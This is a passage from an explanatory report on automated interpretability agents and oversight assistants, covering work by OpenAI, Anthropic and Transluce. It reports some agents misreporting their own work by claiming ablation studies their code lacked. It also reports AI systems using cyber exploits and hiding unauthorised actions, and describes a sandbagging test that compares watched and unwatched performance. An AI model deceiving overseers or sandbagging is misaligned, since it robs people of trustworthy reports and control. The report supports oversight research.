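# Automated interpretability agents as a route to understanding frontier AI models

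## What interpretability agents are and why people want them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. It is needed because developers design a training process, which then sets the billions of numbers that make up the model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. An interpretability agent is an AI system that does part of this research. It starts from a question about another model (the subject model), forms hypotheses about that model's internals, runs experiments to test them and revises its explanation as results come in. Researchers want such agents mainly because human analysis is slow and the subject models are very large.

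### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for example, takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Researchers call the numbers it computes along the way activations. A neuron is one unit within a layer, and its activation on a given token is a single number, high when the neuron "fires" and near zero when it does not. Layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model converts its final numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

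Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model by going through its neurons one at a time and writing down what makes each one fire. A common explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, meaning that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons in a layer if only a few of the concepts are active at once. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns spread over many activations, and take each one to stand for one concept.

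The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. These features are often easier to label than neurons, but the reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

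A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. One such task is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the published circuit for this one task in GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny language model, has 18 attention heads in six groups with different roles.

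### The basic experiment

Observing when a neuron activates shows only a correlation. To learn whether the model uses a component, researchers intervene on it, most often by activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the example of how a model recalls the fact needed to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
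2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the value saved from the Louvre run.
4. See whether the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it has, that component carries information about the landmark.
5. Repeat for the other components.

The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both are in English and ask for a place, so a component that handles English or requests for a place will not show up.

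The direction of the patch also affects what an experiment can detect. If the right answer depends on two components working together, repairing only one of them in a failing run changes nothing, so the experiment misses it. Breaking one in a working run reveals its role. The reverse holds when either component is enough on its own. Real models contain such backups, and breaking one component then has no effect because the other still produces the right answer.

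Patching one component at a time also has a mathematical limit, which *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures in an idealised setting where the output is a cubic polynomial of the components' values. The method cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible polynomials when there are two components, or 71% when there are five. These percentages match the share of terms in which components are multiplied together (three of ten, and 40 of 56). A good analyst therefore has to choose the prompts, the direction and the combination of components carefully, and people would like to automate this judgement.

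### How much work there is

Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons each, or about 2.3 million neurons. If a skilled person could study and describe each neuron in ten minutes, which is optimistic, covering the whole model would take about 380,000 hours, or about 190 years at 2,000 working hours a year. At the same rate, describing the 16 million features in the GPT-4 autoencoder instead of neurons would take over 1,300 years.

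A team of 200 could label the 2.3 million neurons in a year, but studying all their interactions is beyond human reach. The neurons form about 2.6 trillion pairs, not counting groups of three or more, and testing any one pair or group normally requires running the model again. Faster approximations exist, but they lose some accuracy.

Analyzing circuits is also slow. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that understanding the circuits its method revealed took a few hours of human effort, even on prompts of only tens of words. The method captured a fraction of the model's computation on those prompts. Anthropic suggested that AI assistance might help with longer prompts.

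### Four degrees of automation

Existing systems automate this work to four different degrees, and the main difference lies in who decides what evidence to collect.

In one-shot labelling, a fixed procedure gathers the evidence, typically the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly, and a language model writes an explanation in a single pass. A fixed pipeline runs several steps in an order people chose beforehand. Automated Circuit Discovery, for example, finds which components and connections matter for a task. People still have to define the task and, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, work out what each component in the resulting circuit does.

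An interpretability agent chooses its own experiments. Haklay and colleagues built one on Claude Opus 4.1 that investigates a component of a known circuit in rounds. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments, often on prompts it wrote itself. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component, but its explanations matched published human explanations about as well as a one-shot system's did.

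Another approach is the trained explainer, a model trained specifically to turn another model's internal states into plain-language descriptions or answers. The nonprofit Transluce has trained one for neurons. A trained explainer can take little compute to run on millions of components, because it doesn't have to carry out a new investigation for each. Developers can also combine approaches by giving an agent a fixed pipeline or a trained explainer as one of its tools.

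### Explain, simulate, score

The current wave of work goes back to 2023 and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI used GPT-4, then its strongest model, to label every one of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the method, which has three steps:

- **Explain.** GPT-4 sees texts on which the neuron fires strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
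- **Simulate.** GPT-4, now given only the explanation, predicts the neuron's activation on every token of some other text.
- **Score.** A program computes the correlation between predicted and real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

The research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" when the word follows "don't" or "won't". An invented example with this feature shows how the score behaves. Let the real activations on the six words "Don't stop at the bus stop" be 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0.

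| Explanation | Simulated activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" | 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.63 |
| bus travel | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8 | −0.32 |

The middle explanation is wrong but still scores fairly well. On the text "Don't stop the music" it would score perfectly, because it makes the same predictions there as the correct explanation. A wrong explanation can therefore get an excellent score simply because nobody tested it on text that would reveal the error. EleutherAI makes the related criticism that this scoring method favours explanations that are too broad.

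OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, received explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. More capable explainer models did better, but scores fell sharply as the subject model grew, which is a problem for anyone hoping to explain the largest systems.

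A good score also didn't establish what a neuron is for. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might prepare the model to capitalize the next word or might help it count sentences. Telling these apart takes an experiment on the neuron's downstream effects. OpenAI said it wanted models to form, test and revise hypotheses as a human researcher does.

### The first agents: FIND and MAIA

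In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) introduced what they called an automated interpretability agent, along with a test for it. The test consists of over 2,000 small functions whose workings are known, so the agent's answers can be checked. Some are mathematical formulas, some manipulate strings of letters, and some imitate parts of a language model, such as a neuron that responds to one subject. The agent has black-box access, which means it can only feed in inputs and read outputs.

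In one run, for example, GPT-4 received a function tuned to road transport and began by testing six everyday words. "Car" returned 0.98, while "cat", "tree" and the rest returned almost nothing. It then tried "bicycle" (0.41), "airplane" (0.001), "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (0.0004), followed by motorcycles, helicopters and submarines, before it answered that the function picks out ground vehicles. GPT-4 chose to test boats and submarines itself, and those inputs eliminated "transport in general", the kind of overly broad label that a fixed set of texts can fail to rule out.

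Overall, the agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. With GPT-4, it recovered 33% of the numeric functions in code and passed 56% of the language tests on functions that detect a subject. A one-shot method passed 89% of those language tests, but it was given a list of words that included two relevant ones. The agent had to find its own words, and if the subject was arachnids, a search that began with "apple, dog, car" might never reach it. Given the same list, the agent also reached 89%, and on functions that encode facts (such as country to capital) it scored 92%, compared with 74% for the one-shot method. The agent's weak point in 2023 was breadth of search more than reasoning about results.

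Research then moved from artificial functions to real networks. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) presented MAIA, which studies models that process images. MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as input, and a set of tools. It can retrieve the 15 images that most strongly activate a neuron, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and measure how the neuron responds. If a neuron appears to detect bow ties, MAIA can test this with images that show the bow tie on a pet or a child, or that replace it with a plain shirt.

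The team ran MAIA on 100 units in each of three vision models and measured how well its labels predicted activations on new images. MAIA beat MILAN, an earlier one-shot labeller, on all three models, and often equalled human experts who used the same tools. On 85 synthetic neurons whose correct labels were known, human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time. Experts had labelled a quarter of these neurons, and judges preferred MAIA's label to theirs 53% of the time, nearly an even split.

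A more practical trial used a classifier that had learned to recognise dog breeds partly by their backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 neurons and kept the 22 it judged to respond to the dog itself. A classifier using only those neurons was right 84% of the time on images with the backgrounds switched, up from 73% for the original. When GPT-4V, the model MAIA runs on, labelled the neurons in one shot without running experiments, the resulting selection scored only 69%. This is perhaps the best early evidence that experiments matter, though it comes from one synthetic dataset and a small network.

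MAIA needed supervision because it was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from a handful of images, and its image tools sometimes failed to make the edits it requested. Later systems have kept the design but changed the underlying model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let the agent write code more freely. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent, limited to 25 rounds, to label visual concepts.

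### What frontier-scale understanding would require

FIND and MAIA mostly label parts, but people who hope agents will make advanced AI safer usually want explanations of the largest current models that are complete and reliable enough to base safety decisions on. Much disagreement about agents comes from treating three jobs of very different difficulty as one.

Labelling a neuron or feature means describing what makes it fire. This work suits automation well because it divides into millions of separate tasks, each of which a program can score. Even shallow labels have some value. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a merely correlational description can flag a worrying feature for closer study.

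Explaining a behaviour means saying why a model did something, such as why it gave a user false information. This requires a causal account of how the parts of the model that produced the behaviour work together. An investigator can correctly explain a behaviour while leaving most of the model unexamined.

Ruling out a danger means showing that a model will not do a certain thing, including on inputs nobody has tried. One proposal, called enumerative safety, is to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. This requires full coverage, so small error rates matter. Labels that are 99% accurate would still wrongly describe about 23,000 of Llama's neurons. Even a flawless list would not show what the parts do in combination. A developer also cannot rule out a danger by having an agent search for it and find nothing. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that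 MAIA's failure to find a fault is no evidence that the fault is absent.

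## The developers' case: AI researchers will do the analysis that people cannot

The simplest argument for interpretability agents is that an AI that is good enough at research in general will be good enough at interpretability. AI developers already use general-purpose agents to write code, run training experiments and read the results. Interpretability research consists largely of the same activities, so the agents would need no special technology. Developers could then run as many copies as they can pay for.

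Its holders have spread the argument over talks, blog posts and research plans. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Skilled labour is the main thing holding interpretability back.
2. The experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent can do all of them itself.
3. An agent can test its claims by intervening on the subject model, which exposes wrong explanations.
4. AI labour gets cheaper and better with each generation of models.
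5. The analysts therefore improve along with the models they study, and analysis keeps pace.

The first premise has obvious support. Describing every neuron in Llama-3.1 70B by hand would take about 190 working years, and few people have the skills. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah and four colleagues advertised jobs in mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal mechanisms) and described the field as small but growing quickly. Hiring might make the field several times larger, but the work requires a much larger increase.

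### A "dream problem" for research agents

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, argues for the second and third premises. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. An agent needs only a model and some computing power, so it faces few of the delays of an agent working on new medicines, which has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has made a similar point about the limits of AI in general, saying that even an AI able to improve itself could not speed up learning what a drug does over decades of use.

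Tan's next reason is that many findings are causally testable. Suppose an agent claims that a certain attention head helps GPT-2 Small complete the sentence about Mary and John. The agent can disable that head, which is called ablation, and see whether the model becomes less likely to answer "Mary". In many sciences, researchers cannot remove one part of a system and rerun everything else unchanged. Researchers have also published toolkits for these experiments, so an agent doesn't have to build its own.

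Tan adds that general agents can already do the work. A user can ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or Google's Gemini to find a specific circuit in a model, and it will run the experiments. This matters to the developers' case because nobody designed those products for interpretability.

Tan concluded that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. He, Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman were building a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to review the first agent's plan, code and findings. It checks, among other things, whether the code carries out the plan and whether another agent can reproduce the result.

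Some of the failures they found were basic. On a task like the Mary and John sentence, one agent's "validation" never ran the model and only checked whether a component appeared in the agent's own list of components. Other agents reported ablation studies that their code didn't contain, or presented a non-causal check as a causal one. Tan gave examples from work in progress, with no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how common these errors were or whether newer models still make them. But they show a gap in the third premise, because an agent that can easily test a claim may not have done so, and someone still has to check whether it did.

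### Whether the analysts can keep up

When OpenAI published its work on labelling the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, it made an early version of the argument that AI analysts will improve. It presented the project as part of a plan to automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI said the approach was attractive because it scales with the pace of AI development, as better models would write better explanations.

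Better explainers are not enough for the argument to hold, because the subject models grow too. Suppose the next model has twice as many neurons as Llama-3.1 70B. The number of labels doubles, from 2.3 million to 4.6 million, so a developer with a fixed budget needs the cost of each label to halve. The number of pairs of neurons roughly quadruples, from 2.6 trillion to 10.5 trillion, so the cost of testing a pair would have to fall by about three quarters for the same budget to cover the same share of them. OpenAI's explanation scores fell on larger models, which suggests that the individual tasks may also get harder.

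A defender can answer that a good researcher chooses where to look and doesn't need to test every pair. That seems right for explaining a single behaviour, but ruling out a danger requires full coverage.

### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI started a programme called Superalignment based on this idea. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led a team that had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which OpenAI could then run at very large scale.

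The plan had three steps, and interpretability belonged to the second:

- **Train.** Develop a training method that works on tasks people cannot judge well, partly by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems.
- **Validate.** Check whether the resulting model is aligned by automating two searches, one for problematic behaviour and one for problematic internals. OpenAI called the second search automated interpretability.
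- **Stress-test.** Deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that the checks detect them.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it never received the promised 20%. Some of its interpretability work was published after the team was dissolved, including the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. The team's four-year deadline would have been July 2027.

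This history is poor evidence about whether automated interpretability works, because OpenAI closed the team before it had an automated researcher to try. It does point to an unstated premise of the argument, that a developer with plenty of AI labour will use that labour for analysis rather than for building a better model.

### Anthropic's position

Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024 to continue work on automated alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that as AI does more of the work of building AI, automating alignment research becomes increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace.

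Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who built up its interpretability research, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he was a little suspicious of automated interpretability. This was partly because he wants humans to understand neural networks, and he compared himself to mathematicians who feel that a computer's proof doesn't count. He also raised a problem of trust, which he compared to relying on a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. A corrupted compiler can corrupt everything it produces, including the next compiler, and people who use neural networks to check that neural networks are safe face a similar risk. Olah did not consider this a big concern at the time, but wondered about it in the long run.

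The first objection is partly a matter of taste, but it is also practical. If interpretability is meant to let people decide whether to deploy a model, an explanation that only another AI can follow doesn't help them do that.

#### How much research Claude already leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that each developer report how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In it, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

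*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow task types at the bottom. Claude then investigated how each kind of work is done and how much AI takes part. A separate Claude evaluator graded the answer on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" work, a level close to the top of the scale, when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people supervise. Over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

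The estimate supports the premise that AI labour is improving quickly, but it relies on Claude's grading of Claude's role. The jump may also overstate the change in ability, since a modest improvement can move many kinds of work from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The estimate covers AI research and development as a whole, so Claude's share of the interpretability work could be higher or lower.

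The same data are relevant to Tan's worry about review. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to a human reviewer. The checks look for dangerous conduct rather than bad science, but they give an idea of how little of the output people can read. Anthropic also cautioned that the share of computing power that goes to safety is a poor measure of total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models does. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell from that share alone whether a developer was spending enough of its AI labour on analysis.

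Anthropic is also wary of where full automation could lead. The Next Web summarises three possible futures that Anthropic has described. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does much of the development while humans still set the research direction. In the third, AI systems design their own successors. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*, Anthropic said one of the things it is least certain about is whether anyone can solve alignment in the third case. It worried that rare misalignment could compound across generations, becoming more frequent but less understood. The developers' case for interpretability best fits the second future, with people choosing the questions and agents doing the analysis.

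#### The change of priorities in December 2026

The questions that interpretability researchers study have been changing. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team worked mainly on a long-term project to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic research into how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

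One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. White-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations, could catch some problems that the text doesn't reveal.

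Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic wants to find the root causes of these incidents and explain them publicly. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision.

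The change matters to the developers' case because the most striking argument for agents was the number of components to label, and a team that spent years pursuing a complete account of the components no longer has that as its main aim. Demand has moved towards explaining particular behaviours. Each question takes less labour, but incidents keep occurring, and someone has to form and test hypotheses about the model's internals for each one. Agents are already being tried on related work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that auditing agents did better with a tool that turns activations into text.

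### What if the field has the wrong units?

The first premise is probably the weakest. It assumes that researchers know what to do with more labour, which depends on first choosing the right units to analyse. If neurons or features don't correspond to the way the model computes, more agents will only produce more descriptions of the wrong things.

The GPT-4 autoencoder shows how this could happen. If agents labelled all 16 million of its features perfectly, they would have described only the autoencoder's lossy reconstruction. The labels would omit whatever accounts for the rest of GPT-4's ability, and more labellers would not recover it.

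#### Perhaps neurons were the right units

One answer is that the field had good units of analysis from the start. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata began OpenAI's neuron-labelling project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

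Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model used in much of the early interpretability work. Researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

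The 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of language-model neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much more recent model, Cammarata estimates that around 90% have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The tools caused some of the earlier confusion. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to have unrelated functions, but often it was predicting that the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

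If this is right, the developers' case gets much stronger. Researchers could skip the search for a better decomposition and, as Cammarata proposes, study neurons and circuits directly with experiments "at agentic scale". OpenAI has shown interest in the idea and held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

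Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job and on whether weak activations count. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some separate support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons that might be useful for safety work. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Neurons therefore seem to be usable units for some purposes, but these results don't establish that they are the units a complete explanation needs.

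#### Perhaps agents will find better ones

The other answer is that research includes inventing methods. If the present units of analysis are wrong, capable agents can look for better ones, just as human researchers moved from neurons to autoencoder features. The shortage of researchers would then also have delayed the discovery of the missing concepts.

There is now evidence that agents can invent useful methods in a neighbouring field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and used the benchmark results to improve its next attempt.

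Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The agents' methods also performed well on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their results. This last finding gives reason to hope that agents will get past the field's current assumptions, though improving a training method is a smaller step than finding a new way to describe a neural network.

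The more serious difference is that these agents always knew whether an idea had worked, because Chen and colleagues chose faults partly for having public benchmarks that can measure success. They contrast this with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors through. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, also bases his case for automation on progress that can be scored. A search for new units needs a score too, and the obvious candidates have known flaws. An agent that optimised how well its features reconstruct a model's activations could score well without finding anything the model uses, and one that optimised the 2023 explanation score could be rewarded for labels that are too broad.

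Tan describes a more promising test as part of MechEvalAgent. Other agents design situations that the original experiments didn't cover, and the test is whether reading the finding helps an agent predict what the subject model will do in them. A good set of units ought to pass, since explanations that use them would carry over to new cases. But Tan's team found that even human reviewers disagree about whether generalising means that the method should work on other tasks, the insight should apply to other models, or the broader idea should hold in similar contexts.

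## Transluce's case: train specialised models to oversee other models

Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, agrees with the developers that AI will have to do most of the analysis. It doubts that general-purpose agents will be good enough in time, so it wants to train models specifically for the job. It calls such a model an oversight assistant, which helps people turn a question about a subject model into something they can test and then looks for the answer. Some of these questions go beyond interpretability because they concern only the subject model's behaviour or training data, and can be answered without looking inside the model.

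### Who runs Transluce and who pays for it

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce in October 2024. Steinhardt, the chief executive, leads an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, came from MIT and had worked on FIND and MAIA, the first interpretability agents. In their founders' letter, they compared a person studying an AI system to an explorer in a vast cavern, with teams of AI agents mapping its passages. They saw the cavern's size as an advantage because the agents could learn from everything they found there.

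The letter says that tools for understanding AI must be scalable and open. Scalability matters because human labour is limited. Openness matters because AI companies have a commercial interest in finding their own models safe, and because outside experts can find faults only in tools they can inspect. Transluce planned to analyse open-weight models (those anyone can download) in public first, then take the tested methods to developers and governments. It has started working with developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, agreed in November 2026, in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI and assess the company's internal alignment tests.

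A commenter on the letter pointed out a drawback of openness, which is that developers can tune a model until it passes any test they can run themselves. An evaluator that keeps the test private and runs it as a service at least knows how many attempts a developer made.

Transluce has estimated that earned revenue makes up about 20% of its funding, and it relies on donations for much of the rest. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees provided 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees another 6%. These were unrestricted personal donations. Transluce received nothing from AI developers themselves that year, and as of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations. It turns down money that would give a funder editorial control, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

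The policy protects individual evaluations better than it protects the budget. More than a third of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from people who worked at two of the companies whose models it studies, and the policy does not limit that share. A personal donation gives the donor's employer no formal leverage, but Transluce would struggle to replace the money if its findings upset enough donors.

### The argument for specialised overseers

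Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, described the training of specialised agents on vast amounts of safety-relevant data as one of Transluce's founding ideas. Steinhardt set out the full argument in January 2026. It runs roughly like this:

1. As AI systems improve, people find it harder to spot their errors, so people need help with oversight.
2. General-purpose assistants won't be superhuman at oversight until AI is superhuman in general, which is too late.
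3. Skill at oversight therefore has to be separated from general skill.
4. Data can do this, because AI has improved fastest where training data is most plentiful, as in coding and mathematics.
5. Oversight can produce plenty of data, because many of its answers are hard to find but easy to verify.

Transluce and the developers disagree mainly over the second step. The developers argue that the analysts will improve along with the models they study. Steinhardt thinks people already need overseers that are ahead of the models. He adds that AI abilities are uneven, so a model may be better at doing a task than at helping a person check it. But unevenness could equally favour the developers. Much oversight work is writing code and reading results, which developers already train their agents to do, so general agents might become very good at it early. Steinhardt doesn't offer a measurement that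 would settle this.

The fourth step draws on the "bitter lesson" in AI research, which is that simple methods using a lot of data and computing power tend to beat methods that experts design by hand. Transluce takes this as a reason to collect oversight data on a huge scale. A sceptic could argue that the same lesson counts against specialised models, since general models get far more computing power and the next release may overtake a specialist. As early evidence for Transluce's approach, an explainer it built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model described neurons better than GPT-4 did. Transluce has also said that it might fail by building good oversight technology that still can't outpace AI development.

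If the argument holds, a university or nonprofit could lead in oversight without building a frontier model, and without the conflict of interest that comes with selling one. Steinhardt says this is a large part of the reason for founding Transluce.

### Hard to find, easy to verify

As an example of an easily verified answer, Steinhardt describes a coding assistant that sometimes inserts malware into a user's program. The situations in which this happens are difficult to find, but once an investigator has one, anybody can rerun it and look at the code.

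Developers can also use a check like this to train the AI that searches for a behaviour. That AI proposes prompts, the subject model responds, and a judge model (an AI that grades responses) decides whether the behaviour occurred. Training then reinforces the prompts that elicited it. Transluce built its investigator agents this way and used them to search more than 40 million tokens of input. The agents found models that encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions or became angry with users.

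The imbalance between finding and verifying is greatest for claims that something exists. One infected program is enough to prove that a coding assistant can write malware, but no single result can rule out that it ever will. The fifth step of the argument is therefore strong for finding dangers, fairly good for explaining particular behaviours, and much weaker for ruling dangers out.

### Nine kinds of question

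To show that this pattern is common, Steinhardt sorts oversight questions by what they ask and by the kind of data that could answer them:

| Data source | What happened? | What could have happened? | Why did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Find signs of sycophancy in records of agents' work | Find prompts that make a model insert malware | Change part of a prompt and see whether the answer changes |
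| Internal representations | Describe what makes a feature fire | Find inputs that activate a chosen feature | Trace which features led to an answer |
| Training data | Find material on biosecurity in a training set | Find fine-tuning data that would cause a given behaviour | Trace a behaviour back to training examples |

The three columns differ in how easy they are to verify. The middle one closely fits the malware pattern because the investigator can test each proposed prompt, input or dataset directly.

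Answering a "what happened" question usually means summarising more material than anyone can read. One collection of agent records can contain 400 million tokens. A reader can check the examples a summary quotes, but can't easily tell what it leaves out. Steinhardt proposes comparing summaries. If one omits something important, the writer of another can point out the omission and win the comparison. This works as long as a person or another AI writes the better summary.

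For "why" questions, the investigator varies the suspected cause and checks whether the effect changes too, then designs further experiments to distinguish between the remaining explanations. These experiments are easy to run, but their results can be hard to interpret, as with activation patching.

Steinhardt expects progress on one kind of question to help with the others. Good descriptions of features make it easier to trace the causes of a model's answer, and every newly discovered behaviour is another thing to explain. He would judge an assistant by whether people who have worked with it can correctly answer probing questions about the subject model.

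### Writing experiments as programs

In July 2026 Steinhardt published a plan for one model that would handle all these kinds of question. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes writing every experiment as a short Python program. The paper calls this program a Pythonic world model because it treats the subject model as a small world that an experimenter can act on and measure. The program can change the prompt, overwrite activations or fine-tune the subject model, and then read the model's responses or activations. A special command records the results that matter.

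The plan's main example is a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. It takes a description of a kind of task, such as "moderately difficult coding tasks", and does the following:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
2. The subject model does each task twice, once as written and once with a label at the top that marks it as a safety evaluation.
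3. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program subtracts the average rating of the labelled replies from that of the unlabelled ones.
5. It records whether the gap exceeds 1.5, and then it records the description.

Suppose the subject model's replies average 7.8 when nothing indicates that it is being watched and 5.9 when it is given the label. The gap of 1.9 is above the threshold, so the program records "true" and then "moderately difficult coding tasks".

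This program goes from a description to a result, while a person worried about sandbagging wants to go the other way. They want to know which kinds of task produce a large gap. Working back from a result to its likely causes is Bayesian inference, and the answer depends on how often each cause comes up as well as on how often it produces the result. With invented figures for three kinds of task:

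| Kind of task | Share of all runs | Chance of a gap above 1.5 | Both together | Share of the large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 60% | 5% | 3% | 17% |
| Coding | 30% | 20% | 6% | 33% |
| Laboratory biology | 10% | 90% | 9% | 50% |

Large gaps occur in 18% of runs, and half of those runs involve biology. An assistant that has learned this pattern should therefore propose biology tasks half the time when a user asks where the model sandbags.

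The plan is to train a language model on records that reverse the order of the experiment. The program needs the description to start the experiment, but it prints the result first and the description afterwards. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text from what came before, so ordinary next-token training on these records teaches the model to infer the description from the result. Transluce hopes this objective will prove as general for oversight as next-token prediction has been for language.

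### Where the training data would come from

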